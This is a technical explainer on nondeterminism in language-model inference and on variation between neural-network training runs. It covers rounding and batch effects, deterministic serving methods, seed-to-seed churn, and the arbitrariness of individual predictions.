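A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Chatbots usually draw the next token at random using these probabilities, and a setting called the temperature controls how often they pick unlikely tokens. At temperature zero, the program always picks the most likely token. Because this choice isn't random, many users expect the same prompt to produce the same answer every time, but often it doesn't.

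### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of significant digits and drop the rest. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives an example. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) gives 0.1, where 1e20 is a 1 followed by 20 zeros. In the first calculation, adding 0.1 leaves 1e20 unchanged because the 0.1 lies far beyond the last stored digit, so the subtraction gives 0.

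The same problem occurs with less extreme numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4. If it adds them one after another, each sum of 1004 rounds back to 1000, so the total is 1000. If it adds them in pairs, it gets 1000 and 8, and their sum of 1008 rounds to 1010. The exact total is 1012. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, added them in 10,000 shuffled orders, and got 102 different totals.

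A language model with billions of weights performs billions of additions for each token, so the order of those additions can easily affect the last digits of its scores.

### From a busy server to a different word

Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs language models, and all the results were bitwise identical. A GPU has many cores working at once, and a common explanation for varying answers is that the order of a sum depends on which core finishes first. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) likewise attributes the order to the scheduling of parallel work. Thinking Machines Lab quotes a passage from the paper and argues that it misses the main cause. The programs that run a language model rarely let the order depend on which core finishes first. They add in a fixed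 order for an input of a given shape, but the shape changes, and the order can change with it.

A server handles many users' requests together in a batch. If the batch is large, each core can add one request's sum from beginning to end. If the batch is small, some cores would be idle, so the program splits each sum among several cores and then adds their partial results. In the three-digit example, this is the difference between adding the four numbers in sequence and adding them in pairs. The number of people using the service at that moment therefore affects the last digits of everyone's results.

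Whether such a server is deterministic depends on what counts as its input. If the operator replays the same requests in the same batches, the outputs will be the same. But a user who repeats a request may get a different output, because the server also processes other people's requests, which the user can neither see nor control. No text leaks from those requests into the user's. They affect the output only by changing the shape of the calculation.

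Most of these differences have no visible effect because the most likely token usually leads by a wide margin, but the lead can be very small. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another run of the same prompt put "have" ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal at the 280th step of an answer, where one score had moved from 24.625 to 24.5, the smallest change that the usual 16-bit number format can record at that size.

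*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then repeated them on a busy server. The two versions of each output typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference. After one token differed, the model was continuing a different text, and the versions usually diverged almost immediately.

The new text often means the same thing as the old, but the change matters more when a program acts on the output. Qi and colleagues tested 188 requests in which a model had to call a software function, and changing the batch changed the call in two of them.

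### A thousand identical requests

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect on Qwen3-235B, an open model with 235 billion weights. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and collected 1,000 tokens of each answer. The model produced 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City", both of which are correct. This split produced only two groups, so the other distinct answers must have come from further near-ties later in the text.

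The company fixed this by rewriting the *kernels*, the GPU programs that carry out the model's operations. The new kernels are *batch-invariant*, meaning that they add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. Three operations needed new kernels: matrix multiplication, a step that rescales the numbers between layers, and the step in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones. In that last step, an ordinary kernel might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250, or into some other number if more cores are free. The new kernel always uses pieces of 256, with a shorter one at the end. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

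The company measured the slowdown on a smaller model with 8 billion weights. Producing 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels and 42 seconds with an improved version. The improved version took about 60% longer than the standard software.

Batch invariance makes output repeatable only if each kernel gives the same result whenever it repeats the same calculation. Thinking Machines Lab describes this as normal for language models, but Qi and colleagues found that a model on NVIDIA's H100 processor produced different texts from the same prompt even when it handled one request at a time. The differences disappeared when they switched off the default attention software. Anyone who needs identical answers therefore has to test the actual installation, even if it serves only one user.

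### Storing more digits

Another approach is to make the rounding errors so small that they rarely change a token. Most language models run in a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps between two and three decimal digits, while the 32-bit format FP32 keeps about seven.

Yuan and colleagues compared these formats on four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, at temperature zero. They ran each test in 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The largest effect was on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. On 30 problems from a mathematics competition, its accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups, or roughly three problems. The length of its answer to each problem had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens, averaged over the problems. In FP32, both standard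 deviations were zero.

On a larger set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy in BF16 varied by only about 1 point, although more than 90% of its answers differed in wording between set-ups. Most of these differences evidently didn't change the final result or cancelled out in the average. In FP32, only 2.2% of the answers differed. In BF16, the two models that didn't reason at length were steadier, with a standard deviation of about 2 points on the competition problems.

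FP32 roughly doubles the memory and time a model needs. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers differed between set-ups. Extra precision can't guarantee that a particular answer will repeat, because some near-ties are too close for FP32 to separate reliably. But it does help when the type or number of GPUs changes, which batch-invariant kernels alone don't cover.

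### Cheaper ways to a guarantee

Developers soon built batch-invariant kernels into SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports tests in which the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials, while the deterministic mode produced only one in every test. The deterministic mode took about 34% longer on average with two of the three supported kernel libraries, and LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging. In September 2025 it didn't yet support mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks.

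One deterministic request can slow down every request in its batch. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together in SGLang and measured 931 tokens a second in normal mode. When one of the 11 had to be deterministic, the whole batch switched to the slower kernels, and output fell to about 415 tokens a second.

LLM-42 generates tokens with the fast kernels, then checks them and shows users only the ones it has confirmed. Suppose it has one confirmed token and has quickly generated three more. It runs all four through the model again in a checking pass that always has the same shape, so the pass always adds numbers in the same order. If the pass yields the same three tokens, the system keeps them and adds a fourth that the pass has produced. If the second token differs, the system keeps the first, takes the checking pass's version of the second, discards the third and continues from there. It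 also replaces the stored intermediate results for those tokens, because an old rounding difference could otherwise affect later tokens.

Checking is fairly fast because a GPU can process many known tokens at once but must generate new ones one at a time. When one of 11 requests had to be deterministic, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens a second. Longer checks use the GPU more efficiently but waste more work after a mismatch. In one test, recomputed tokens amounted to about 7% with checks of 32 tokens and 46% with checks of 256, so the system checks short stretches of several requests together.

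The amount of extra computation varies a lot between models. On a collection of real conversations, Gond and colleagues had to recompute only 0.3% of tokens with an 8-billion-weight Llama model, even when every request needed a deterministic answer. In *CORUN*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested LLM-42 on conversations from the same collection. They had to discard 18% of tokens with a Qwen model of similar size and 45% with a mixture-of-experts model. They suggest that in a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny difference can send a token to a different sub-network, which makes later calculations diverge much faster.

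CoRun, a system by Zhao and colleagues, avoids checking. It relies on most standard kernels treating every position in a batch of a given size alike. It processes each new prompt separately, so other requests can't affect the shape of the calculation. When generating output, it pads the batch with dummy entries to a fixed size, such as 256 requests. A request's sums then stay the same even if its position or the other requests in the batch change.

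They also prove that this works if the kernels have the stated property. Processing the prompt by itself always leaves the model in the same state. If two runs are in the same state before a token, the fixed shape gives them the same scores, so they choose the same token and are in the same state before the next one, and so on to the end of the answer. In a test with 32 prompts on each of three large models, the tokens and their probabilities matched exactly whether a prompt ran alone or in a batch of 32. The test covered only eight tokens per prompt, while the Feynman answers agreed for 102, but it compared exact probabilities, which is a much stricter test than comparing words.

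The dummy entries waste little computation when the server is full. In one measurement, a writing step took 19.4 milliseconds with standard kernels, 32.6 with CoRun and 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels. But with a single active request, CoRun became slower than batch-invariant kernels once the batch size exceeded 64. CoRun therefore suits large jobs, such as an overnight benchmark, better than a chat service with quiet periods.

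Qi and colleagues' system, BlockLock, lets prompts share a batch even while the model processes them. Ordinary batching pads every prompt to the length of the longest, so one long prompt changes the shape of the whole batch. BlockLock instead sorts prompts into length classes and gives every request in a class a row of the same fixed width. A second version packs the prompts end to end, with the protected request always last, and generates an answer only for that request.

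Qi and colleagues set out three conditions for bitwise identical scores. The protected request must always occupy the same layout, every operation must give the same result when repeated on the same shape, and the stored results must pass unchanged from the reading stage to the writing stage. They ran each request ten times alongside different requests and compared the runs in pairs. The text was identical in 53% of pairs with ordinary batching and in all pairs with BlockLock.

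The guarantee doesn't extend to a different batch size, so a request that runs with three others may get a different answer when it runs with seven. In exchange, the slowdown can be very small. With four requests per batch and short answers, the fixed-width version took 5–7% longer on average than the normal mode of vLLM, another widely used program for running language models. But in a code-editing test with requests of very different lengths, it took 44% longer than ordinary batching.

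| Method | How it controls the order of sums | What can change without affecting the answer | Cost in its developers' tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang's deterministic mode | Kernels add in one order at every batch size | Number and content of other requests | Mostly 25–45% more time |
| LLM-42 | Checks tokens in passes of a fixed shape and redoes mismatches | Number and content of other requests | About 2% fewer tokens a second with one protected request in 11; up to 11% of tokens recomputed when all are protected |
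| CoRun | Reads prompts one at a time and pads the batch when writing | Number, content and arrival order of other requests | 68% more time per writing step in one test; much more when few requests are active |
| BlockLock | Fixes the batch size and the width of each row | Content and length of other requests within the chosen layout | 5–7% more time for short answers; 44% in one code-editing test |

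The developers tested different models under different loads, so comparing the slowdowns they measured doesn't give a reliable ranking. For example, Qi and colleagues found that a version of CoRun was more than three times slower than BlockLock, but they tested it with only four requests at a time, the kind of load CoRun handles worst.

### Random choices with a fixed seed

These differences are accidental, whereas the random draw that chatbots use at higher temperatures is deliberate. A developer can repeat the random numbers by fixing the seed, but the token also depends on the probabilities, which can still differ between runs. Suppose the program lays the tokens end to end on a scale from 0 to 1, gives each a length equal to its probability, and draws the number 0.48. In the first of the two runs with "know" and "have", "know" covers 0 to 0.4975, so the program picks it. In the second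 run, "know" reaches only 0.4664, so the program picks "have" with the same random number.

A server also has to give each request its own random numbers. If all requests drew from one shared sequence, a new request could take a number that would otherwise have gone to another. SGLang computes the numbers from each request's seed with a fixed formula, and CoRun attaches a separate sequence to each request. If sums are also computed in a fixed order, a randomly drawn answer is exactly repeatable for a given seed, though a different seed can give a different answer.

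If the order of the sums is not fixed, rounding adds variation beyond what developers intend. Yuan and colleagues averaged four randomly drawn answers to each of the 500 problems and compared six set-ups. For the DeepSeek model, average accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.32 points in BF16 and 0.10 in FP32. On the 30 competition problems, with 64 answers to each, the standard deviation was lower in BF16 (0.37) than in FP32 (0.74). They attribute this reversal to the small number of problems.

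Image generators have the same weakness. Many start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture, so users often assume that the prompt and seed determine the image. Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible by Seed?*, tested six generators on three types of GPU. Exact replays always gave bitwise identical images. But when they kept the prompt and seed and generated the image in a batch instead of alone, five of the six models produced a different image in essentially every case.

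The size of the change depended on the model and the number format. Conde and colleagues used a standard similarity score that is 1 for identical images. FLUX 3 Klein scored about 0.999 in BF16, a difference nobody would notice, but about 0.89 in an 8-bit format. HiDream-O1 was the only one of the six models to produce bitwise identical images, which it did in BF16 and in one 8-bit format. In another 8-bit format, its score fell to 0.69.

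Output changed most in two models that build an image piece by piece, with average scores of about 0.6 and 0.4 over 100 prompts. One different piece can probably change the rest of the image, as one different token can change the rest of a language model's answer.

Most of the altered images were as good as the originals, but some were worse. Qwen-Image drew a scoreboard with correct digits when it generated the image alone, but with wrong or corrupted digits when it generated the image in a batch. It also turned slanted stripes into a crosshatch. Conde and colleagues included many prompts for fine patterns because small numerical changes are most likely to show up in them, so everyday pictures may change less.

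They also tested whether the other prompts in a batch affect the image. For four prompts on one of the piece-by-piece models, they kept the batch size at eight and changed the other prompts and the position in the batch. Each prompt's image stayed bitwise identical, though it always differed from the one the model produced when it ran the prompt alone. CoRun and BlockLock rely on this behaviour for text. Conde and colleagues know of no similar remedy tested on image generators.

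### What bitwise identity covers

With any of the four methods in the table, a developer can get bitwise identical text from a fixed model for a given prompt, however busy the server is. This requires keeping the same weights, temperature, seed, number format, GPU type and count, and versions of all software. BlockLock also requires the same batch size and row width.

New hardware, new kernel versions, other number formats or a different division of the model among GPUs can alter the order of the sums or the rounding itself. Zhao and colleagues explicitly exclude these changes from their guarantee. An auditor who wants to reproduce a text exactly in five years should therefore keep the weights, the old software and a working GPU of the same type. Customers of a commercial service usually can't see or control these details, and the provider may change them or introduce faults.

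Some developers are trying to remove the remaining conditions. Zhao and colleagues describe newer kernels that add numbers in the same order even when the number of GPUs changes. *RepDL* (2025), a Microsoft project, addresses differences between platforms as well as between runs.

None of these methods limits how much an answer can change when the prompt is reworded. If a user writes "Tell me of Richard Feynman" instead of "Tell me about Richard Feynman", the numbers the model computes change by far more than a rounding error. Since a rounding error can sometimes change an answer, a different word can too. A deterministic model can therefore give contradictory answers to the two prompts and repeat each one exactly, just as a deterministic aircraft detector can fail EASA's condition for stability. A tester who wants to know how the model handles rewording has to try many versions of the question.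 Deterministic software makes the results easier to interpret, because any difference between the answers must come from the wording and not from the load on the server.

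## Experiments on training the same model more than once

A rounding error in a fixed model usually leaves the output unchanged, but occasionally it changes a word. Training is more sensitive because the program uses each result to make the next adjustment to the weights. An error in the last stored digit can grow until two runs on the same data produce different models. In nearly all the neural networks researchers have tested, the retrained models have almost the same overall accuracy but make mistakes on different cases.

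### A change of one bit

People often blame the random starting weights for differences between runs. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They varied four sources of randomness one at a time, holding the others fixed: the starting weights, the order of the pictures, the random cropping and flipping of training pictures, and rounding differences in the GPU software. For each source, they trained 100 copies of a 14-layer network.

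The source of variation made almost no difference to how often two copies of the model disagreed. They disagreed on 10.7% of the test pictures when only the starting weights varied, 10.6% when only the order of the training data varied, 10.5% when only the rounding varied, and 10.7% when everything varied at once. This share is called the *churn*, the proportion of predictions that change when one model replaces another of similar accuracy.

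Summers and Dinneen then looked for the smallest change that would make results vary as much as new seeds do. They fixed every random choice, picked one weight in the first layer, and changed it by the smallest amount a 32-bit number can record, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The accuracy of the original and altered networks differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the training data (an *epoch*), 2.33 after two, and 10.42 after three. Both networks ended at about 90%, but over 100 such trials the average churn was 10.6%, practically the same as with new seeds.

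Even a tiny change to the weights during training can therefore affect the final model as much as changing the seed. Suppose a bank deletes one customer's record and retrains its scoring model with the same seed. The first weight update that would have used the record comes out slightly different, and the new model's predictions will probably differ from the old model's about as often as if the bank had also changed the seed.

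The same thing happened in a small language model, where the churn was 17.7% after a one-bit change and 17.4% with all sources varied. The effect was weaker for handwritten digits, an easy task on which the network was right more than 99% of the time. A one-bit change produced a churn of 0.30%, compared with 0.56% with all sources varied.

### The cost of identical training

Developers can prevent these differences by making every step of training deterministic. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that fixing all the random choices gave zero churn on a CPU. With the same precautions on a GPU, the runs' weights diverged within 100 steps and the final churn was significant. Software for training on GPUs often lets parallel calculations add their results in whatever order they finish, because enforcing a fixed order would take longer.

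Fixing the seed alone does little to make training repeatable on a GPU. In *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) repeatedly trained a standard 50-layer network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Churn, the share of predictions that differed between two runs, was 14.89% when only the deliberate random choices varied and 14.68% when the seed was fixed and only the rounding varied.

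In the same experiments, deterministic mode, which removes the rounding differences, increased processing time for widely used networks by 1% to 85% on one type of GPU and by up to 111% on an older type. A small network with large filters slowed down the most, taking about 7.5 times as long in deterministic mode on the older GPU. Deterministic mode restricts the software to a few kernels, so it can't choose the fastest one for each calculation.

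Google's TPU chips are deterministic by design, and networks retrained on them with a fixed seed had identical accuracy. But the chips add numbers in the order they receive them. When Zhuang and colleagues put all 50,000 training pictures into a single batch and shuffled them, the networks' predictions differed, although their order within the batch shouldn't matter mathematically.

Even very short training runs can produce different results. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) reports that training a small network 1,000 times, for ten epochs each time, produced 1,000 different sets of weights. A deterministic run took 0.48 seconds, compared with 0.18 seconds for a nondeterministic one.

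There is less evidence on larger systems. Hatta calls bit-exact training difficult but not impossible, and cites a team that exactly reproduced six open-source models and one commercial one. The team recorded the random choices of the first run, replayed them in the second, and patched the operations that gave varying results. Hatta also reports that the developers of PyTorch, a widely used training program, say training can be repeatable on a given platform and software release, but do not generally guarantee identical bits across different kinds of processor. Zhuang and colleagues did not study training spread over many machines, which is how developers train large language models. Those models are also expensive to train a second time, which makes it harder to check whether the first run was repeatable.

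### Sixty thousand runs at each length

Most developers don't make their training exactly repeatable, so it matters how much the resulting models differ in quality. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023, later revised), Jordan measured this by training 240,000 networks with the same nine-layer design on the same CIFAR-10 images, 60,000 for each of four training lengths. Within each length, only the seed varied.

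| Training length | Standard deviation of test accuracy | Gap between best and worst run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 epochs (untrained) | 1.87 points | 13.2 points |
| 4 epochs | 0.56 | 6.6 |
| 16 epochs | 0.19 | 1.7 |
| 64 epochs | 0.15 | 1.4 |

After 64 epochs, average accuracy was 94.42%, but the best seeds gave more than 95%. Researchers at the time were publishing improvements smaller than this difference as progress. To find out whether these networks were really better, Jordan divided the 10,000 test pictures into two halves. The quarter of networks that did best on the first half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the second. But among networks trained for a short time, those that did well on one half also tended to do well on the other.

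A fully trained network's score behaves like the result of 10,000 separate coin flips, one for each test picture and each with its own bias. After 64 epochs, 36.2% of the networks classified one picture correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. The share that got both right was 21.83%, close to the 21.97% expected if the successes were independent. Among the roughly 50 million pairs of test pictures, only five differed from independence by more than 2 percentage points.

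This gives a way to estimate how much accuracy would vary on an unlimited supply of similar pictures. Write *n* for the number of test pictures and *e*ᵢ for the share of runs that get picture *i* wrong. The estimate of the underlying variance is

n/(n − 1) × [variance of the test error − (1/n²) Σ eᵢ(1 − eᵢ)]

The sum is the variance that independent coin flips would produce, and the formula subtracts it. After 64 epochs of training, coin flips would give a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured one was 0.149. That leaves a standard deviation of only about 0.03 points in underlying accuracy. After 4 epochs, the remaining standard deviation is 0.52 points, so networks trained this briefly do differ in quality.

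A developer who trains a network to completion many times and keeps the best scorer is therefore mostly picking the run that was luckiest on one set of pictures. But networks with equal accuracy can still behave differently. In a related test, Jordan trained networks for 128 epochs, and two runs with different seeds disagreed on 5.19% of pictures.

### Why calibrated runs have to disagree

Jordan's explanation for this variation depends on *calibration*, the agreement between probabilities and observed frequencies. Here the probability is the share of networks that vote for a label. Suppose a developer trains many networks to tell cats from dogs and collects all the pictures that 70% of the networks call a cat. The votes are calibrated if 70% of those pictures show cats, and if the same holds for every other share.

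In that group, 30% of the networks are wrong about each cat and 70% are wrong about each dog. The average error is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%. Each picture's result is right in some runs and wrong in others, with a variance of 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, which is half the error. The same calculation works for any share *q*, because the error is 2*q*(1 − *q*) and the variance is *q*(1 − *q*). Averaging over *n* pictures gives Jordan's theorem for two classes:

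expected variance of the test error = error/(2n) + (1 − 1/n) × underlying variance

The last term is tiny for fully trained networks on familiar data. With an error of 5% and 10,000 test examples, the first term is 0.05/20,000, or 0.0000025. Its square root is 0.0016, so test accuracy should have a standard deviation of about 0.16 percentage points from seed to seed. A million test examples would reduce that to 0.016 points, but the networks would disagree with one another just as often.

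Jordan checked the formula by sorting the ten CIFAR-10 categories into two groups in 511 ways and training networks to tell the groups apart. The predictions matched the measurements with a squared correlation of 0.996. For *k* classes, there is only a lower limit on the variance, error/(nk). With ten classes and an error of 5.58%, the lower limit on the standard deviation is about 0.075 points, half of what Jordan measured.

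The theorem applies only to training procedures that make random choices, and only if the votes are calibrated, so it does not imply that every learning system must vary. A linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, does not meet the calibration condition. Its training problem is convex, and with a penalty on large weights, every run approaches a single best solution. When Jordan repeatedly trained such a model on CIFAR-10, its accuracy had a standard deviation below 0.01 points. Summers and Dinneen altered one bit of a linear model's starting weights and found that no test prediction changed. Adding one hidden layer raised the standard deviation to as much as 0.28 points.

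Retrained copies of the linear model almost always agree, even on pictures they get wrong, so their votes can't be calibrated. This matters little, because a model's probabilities can indicate uncertainty without changing its answer. If a single network assigns a 70% probability of a cat to each picture in the group above, and 70% of them are cats, its probabilities are calibrated, and every retrained copy could assign the same 70%. The disagreement between copies comes from ordinary network training, and the theorem doesn't imply that accuracy requires it.

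### Using disagreement to estimate error

In the cats and dogs example, two randomly chosen networks disagree about a picture in the 70% group with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, which is again 42%. When the votes are calibrated, the average disagreement between runs therefore equals the average error. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) proved this for any number of classes and any source of randomness.

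They also measured it, using 100 networks for each source of randomness, with 10,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures per network.

| What differs between two networks | Average error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the pictures only | 33.5% | 30.2% |
| Training pictures only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Training pictures and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |

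In principle, two networks' disagreement could be anything from zero to twice their error. In this experiment, it was about 31% with a new seed and rose only to about 35% when the networks were given entirely different training pictures.

The result suggests a way to estimate error without labels. A developer could train two networks, run both on unlabelled pictures, and use the share on which they disagree as the estimate. Jiang and colleagues proved that the estimate can be off by no more than a measure of how badly calibrated the votes are. But they acknowledge that a developer who doesn't know whether the votes are calibrated would need labels to find out, which the test was meant to avoid.

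Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, think this makes the theory impractical. They show that calibration can deteriorate as disagreement rises, which is when a warning would be most useful. The ImageNet experiments support their view. Summers and Dinneen's 18-layer network had an error of 28.1% but a churn of 20.7%, so disagreement would have understated the error by roughly a quarter. The 50-layer network of Zhuang and colleagues had an error of about 23.4% and a churn of about 15%, an understatement of roughly a third. Disagreement was lower than error because the retrained copies shared many of their mistakes.

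Distribution shift can weaken the match between how often two training runs disagree and how often they are wrong. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one style of picture (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on the others. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement roughly matched error in most combinations, but not when they were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

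### Where retrained models differ in quality

Jordan's finding that all seeds are about equally good also depends on the test data resembling the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and estimated the underlying variation in their accuracy on five sets of pictures. The standard deviation was 0.034 points on the ordinary test set and 0.071 on a second set collected in the same way. It was much larger on three sets with deliberately different pictures: 0.179 on photographs of objects in unusual settings, 0.181 on artistic renditions, and 0.257 on sketches. With the variation found on sketches, about 50 runs are enough to expect two networks whose accuracy differs by more than a point. Jordan couldn't explain why the variation appears when the test data differ from the training data.

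A developer who tests only on familiar pictures wouldn't notice these differences. Two aircraft detectors trained from different seeds could pass an acceptance test with the same score, but one could be better in haze, which the test didn't include.

Averages can also hide variation within familiar data. Zhuang and colleagues found that accuracy for a single category could vary up to 4 times as much between runs as overall accuracy on CIFAR-10, and up to 23 times as much on a similar collection with 100 categories. Some of this is expected because each category has fewer test pictures. But the variation was also greatest for rare groups. In one test, the network had to detect an attribute in photographs of celebrities, and only 0.8% of the training pictures showed men with that attribute. The network's miss rate for men varied 4.6 times as much between runs as its miss rate for everyone.

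### Arbitrary decisions about people

Two models with the same average accuracy can make different decisions about the same loan applicant. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured how much decisions about individuals depend on which model is used. They resampled the training data before each run, so their results mainly concern data variance rather than the effect of the seed.

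Their measure is *self-consistency*, the probability that two models from the same training procedure give a person the same answer. If *B* models vote and *B*₀ say no while *B*₁ say yes, the estimate is

1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

Self-consistency is 1 when the vote is unanimous and about 0.5 when the models split evenly. With 101 models, a value of 0.7 corresponds to a vote of about 83 to 18.

Cooper and colleagues applied this to COMPAS, a much-studied set of records for predicting whether people will commit another crime. They trained 101 random forests, a standard type of model that combines many decision trees. About half of the people in the test data had a self-consistency below 0.7. For nearly a quarter it was close to 0.5, so their predictions were essentially coin tosses. The models' average error rates were still quite similar across racial groups, so a check that compared only those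 averages would have missed the problem.

The proportion of arbitrary predictions depends heavily on the task. In Old Adult, another standard data set, predictions for most people had a self-consistency above 0.9, although predictions about men were more arbitrary than those about women.

As a remedy, Cooper and colleagues propose letting many models vote and withholding the prediction when self-consistency is too low. With a threshold of 0.75 on Old Adult, the error on the remaining cases was 8%, against 17% for single forests. The program would have been wrong on nearly 40% of the cases it declined. But on COMPAS, the same threshold would exclude almost half of the people, and somebody would have to decide their cases in another way. If the program first averages groups of models and then lets the averages vote, it declines fewer cases but makes more errors.

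Single models often had very different error rates for different groups, but voting had the unexpected effect of removing most of these gaps, which disappeared in the average over many models. The researchers concluded that many published findings of unfairness on standard data sets are unreliable, because earlier studies had tested only a handful of models. An auditor can examine one model to establish whether it treats groups differently, but needs many training runs to establish whether the training procedure tends to produce such models.

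### Language models across seeds

Few developers can afford to train a large language model even twice, so the recent evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading ones, often with only a few seeds. *PolyPythias* (2025) has the broadest set of runs, with nine new seeds for each of five model sizes between 14 million and 410 million weights. Most runs went much the same way, but a few were outliers.

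Average scores over many tests are usually steady from one seed to another. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) studies training a model on artificial data before ordinary training. Three seeds gave average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, and the benefit of the artificial data was also steady, at 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. On a grammar test, however, the ordinary model's score varied by 1.6 points between seeds. The apparent effect of the artificial data ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9, so a researcher with only one seed could have concluded either that it harms grammar or that it helps.

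Changing some of the data has a similar effect. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a model with 1.6 billion weights for which the last 10% of training was run three times, each time on different text. The three resulting models had average scores of 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6, but their scores on one test of common sense ranged from 63.1 to 64.8. Since the models shared most of their training, these differences probably understate the variation between models trained separately from the start.

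*Physics of Language Models* reports that test accuracy varied greatly over eight seeds, except on a common-sense test called HellaSwag, where it stayed fairly stable. The choice of test therefore affects how repeatable a model appears. Similarly, Fehlauer and colleagues found that models from different seeds came to agree faster and more reliably on function words, such as "the", than on words that carry the content.

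It is not settled whether all sources of randomness matter equally for language models. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i* (2026) trained seven more copies of a small model and found that the starting weights mattered quite a lot while other randomness in training had little effect, though seven models are too few to be sure. This finding seems to contradict Summers and Dinneen, but the length of training may explain the difference. In Jordan's image experiments, varying one source alone gave 25–40% less spread than varying all of them when training lasted one epoch, but the same spread when it lasted 64 epochs. Language models typically see most of their text only once or a few times, so small differences may have less chance to grow.

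Developers often *fine-tune* a language model, or train it further on a small set of examples for one task. This can be much less stable than training from scratch. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, an older language model, 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. For the smaller size, the underlying accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.21 points, and the seeds that did best on one set of examples were hardly better than the rest on another. For the larger size, the standard deviation was 2.08 points, so some runs really were better than others and it makes sense to try several seeds and keep the best.

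*Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test of whether one trained or fine-tuned model is typical of its training procedure. For each example, the researchers record the margin by which the model prefers one answer to the other. They then compare the distribution of these margins with the average distribution over many runs, and measure what share of the examples they would have to discount before the two look alike. The test can reveal differences between models with equal accuracy. It doesn't replace churn, because two models can have the same distribution of margins and still favour different people.

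### Measured remedies for churn

Deterministic training removes churn only when the data, code and machine all stay the same. A developer who expects to retrain on different data needs a method that makes the result less sensitive to change. Summers and Dinneen compared several such methods on CIFAR-10, training 100 models with each while all sources of randomness were active. In the table, "variability" is the average of five measures, including churn and the spread of accuracy.

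| Method | Churn | Reduction in variability | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 10.7% | None | 1 |
| Single network, averaged over a picture and its mirror image | 8.2% | 21% | 1 |
| Single network, averaged over mirrored and cropped copies | 6.9% | 37% | 1 |
| Average of 2 networks | 6.9% | 39% | 2 |
| Average of 5 snapshots from one run | 6.1% | 48% | 1 |
| Snapshots plus mirrored and cropped copies | 4.6% | 61% | 1 |
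| Average of 5 networks | 4.1% | 67% | 5 |
| Average of 20 networks | 2.0% | 81% | 20 |

Averaging separate networks reduces the variation between training runs the most, for the reasons given by the bias-variance decomposition. An average of two networks was also 1.8 percentage points more accurate than a single network. But the gains shrink as more networks are added, and two averages of 20 networks each still disagreed on about 200 of the 10,000 test pictures.

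The snapshot method produces several models from one training run. The training program repeatedly lowers the size of its adjustments to zero and raises it again, saving the weights each time it reaches zero. This avoids the extra computation in training, but not the extra computation on each query. Snapshots reduced churn from 20.7% to 14.4% on ImageNet but made practically no difference on handwritten digits.

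Some ordinary design choices also reduce the variation between runs. Zhuang and colleagues added batch normalization, a step that rescales the numbers between layers, to a small network, and the standard deviation of its accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.30 percentage points. Jordan found that randomly cropping and flipping the training pictures also reduces variation. Networks trained without cropping and flipping had the same average accuracy as networks trained with them on only a fifth of the data, but 3.5 times the variance.

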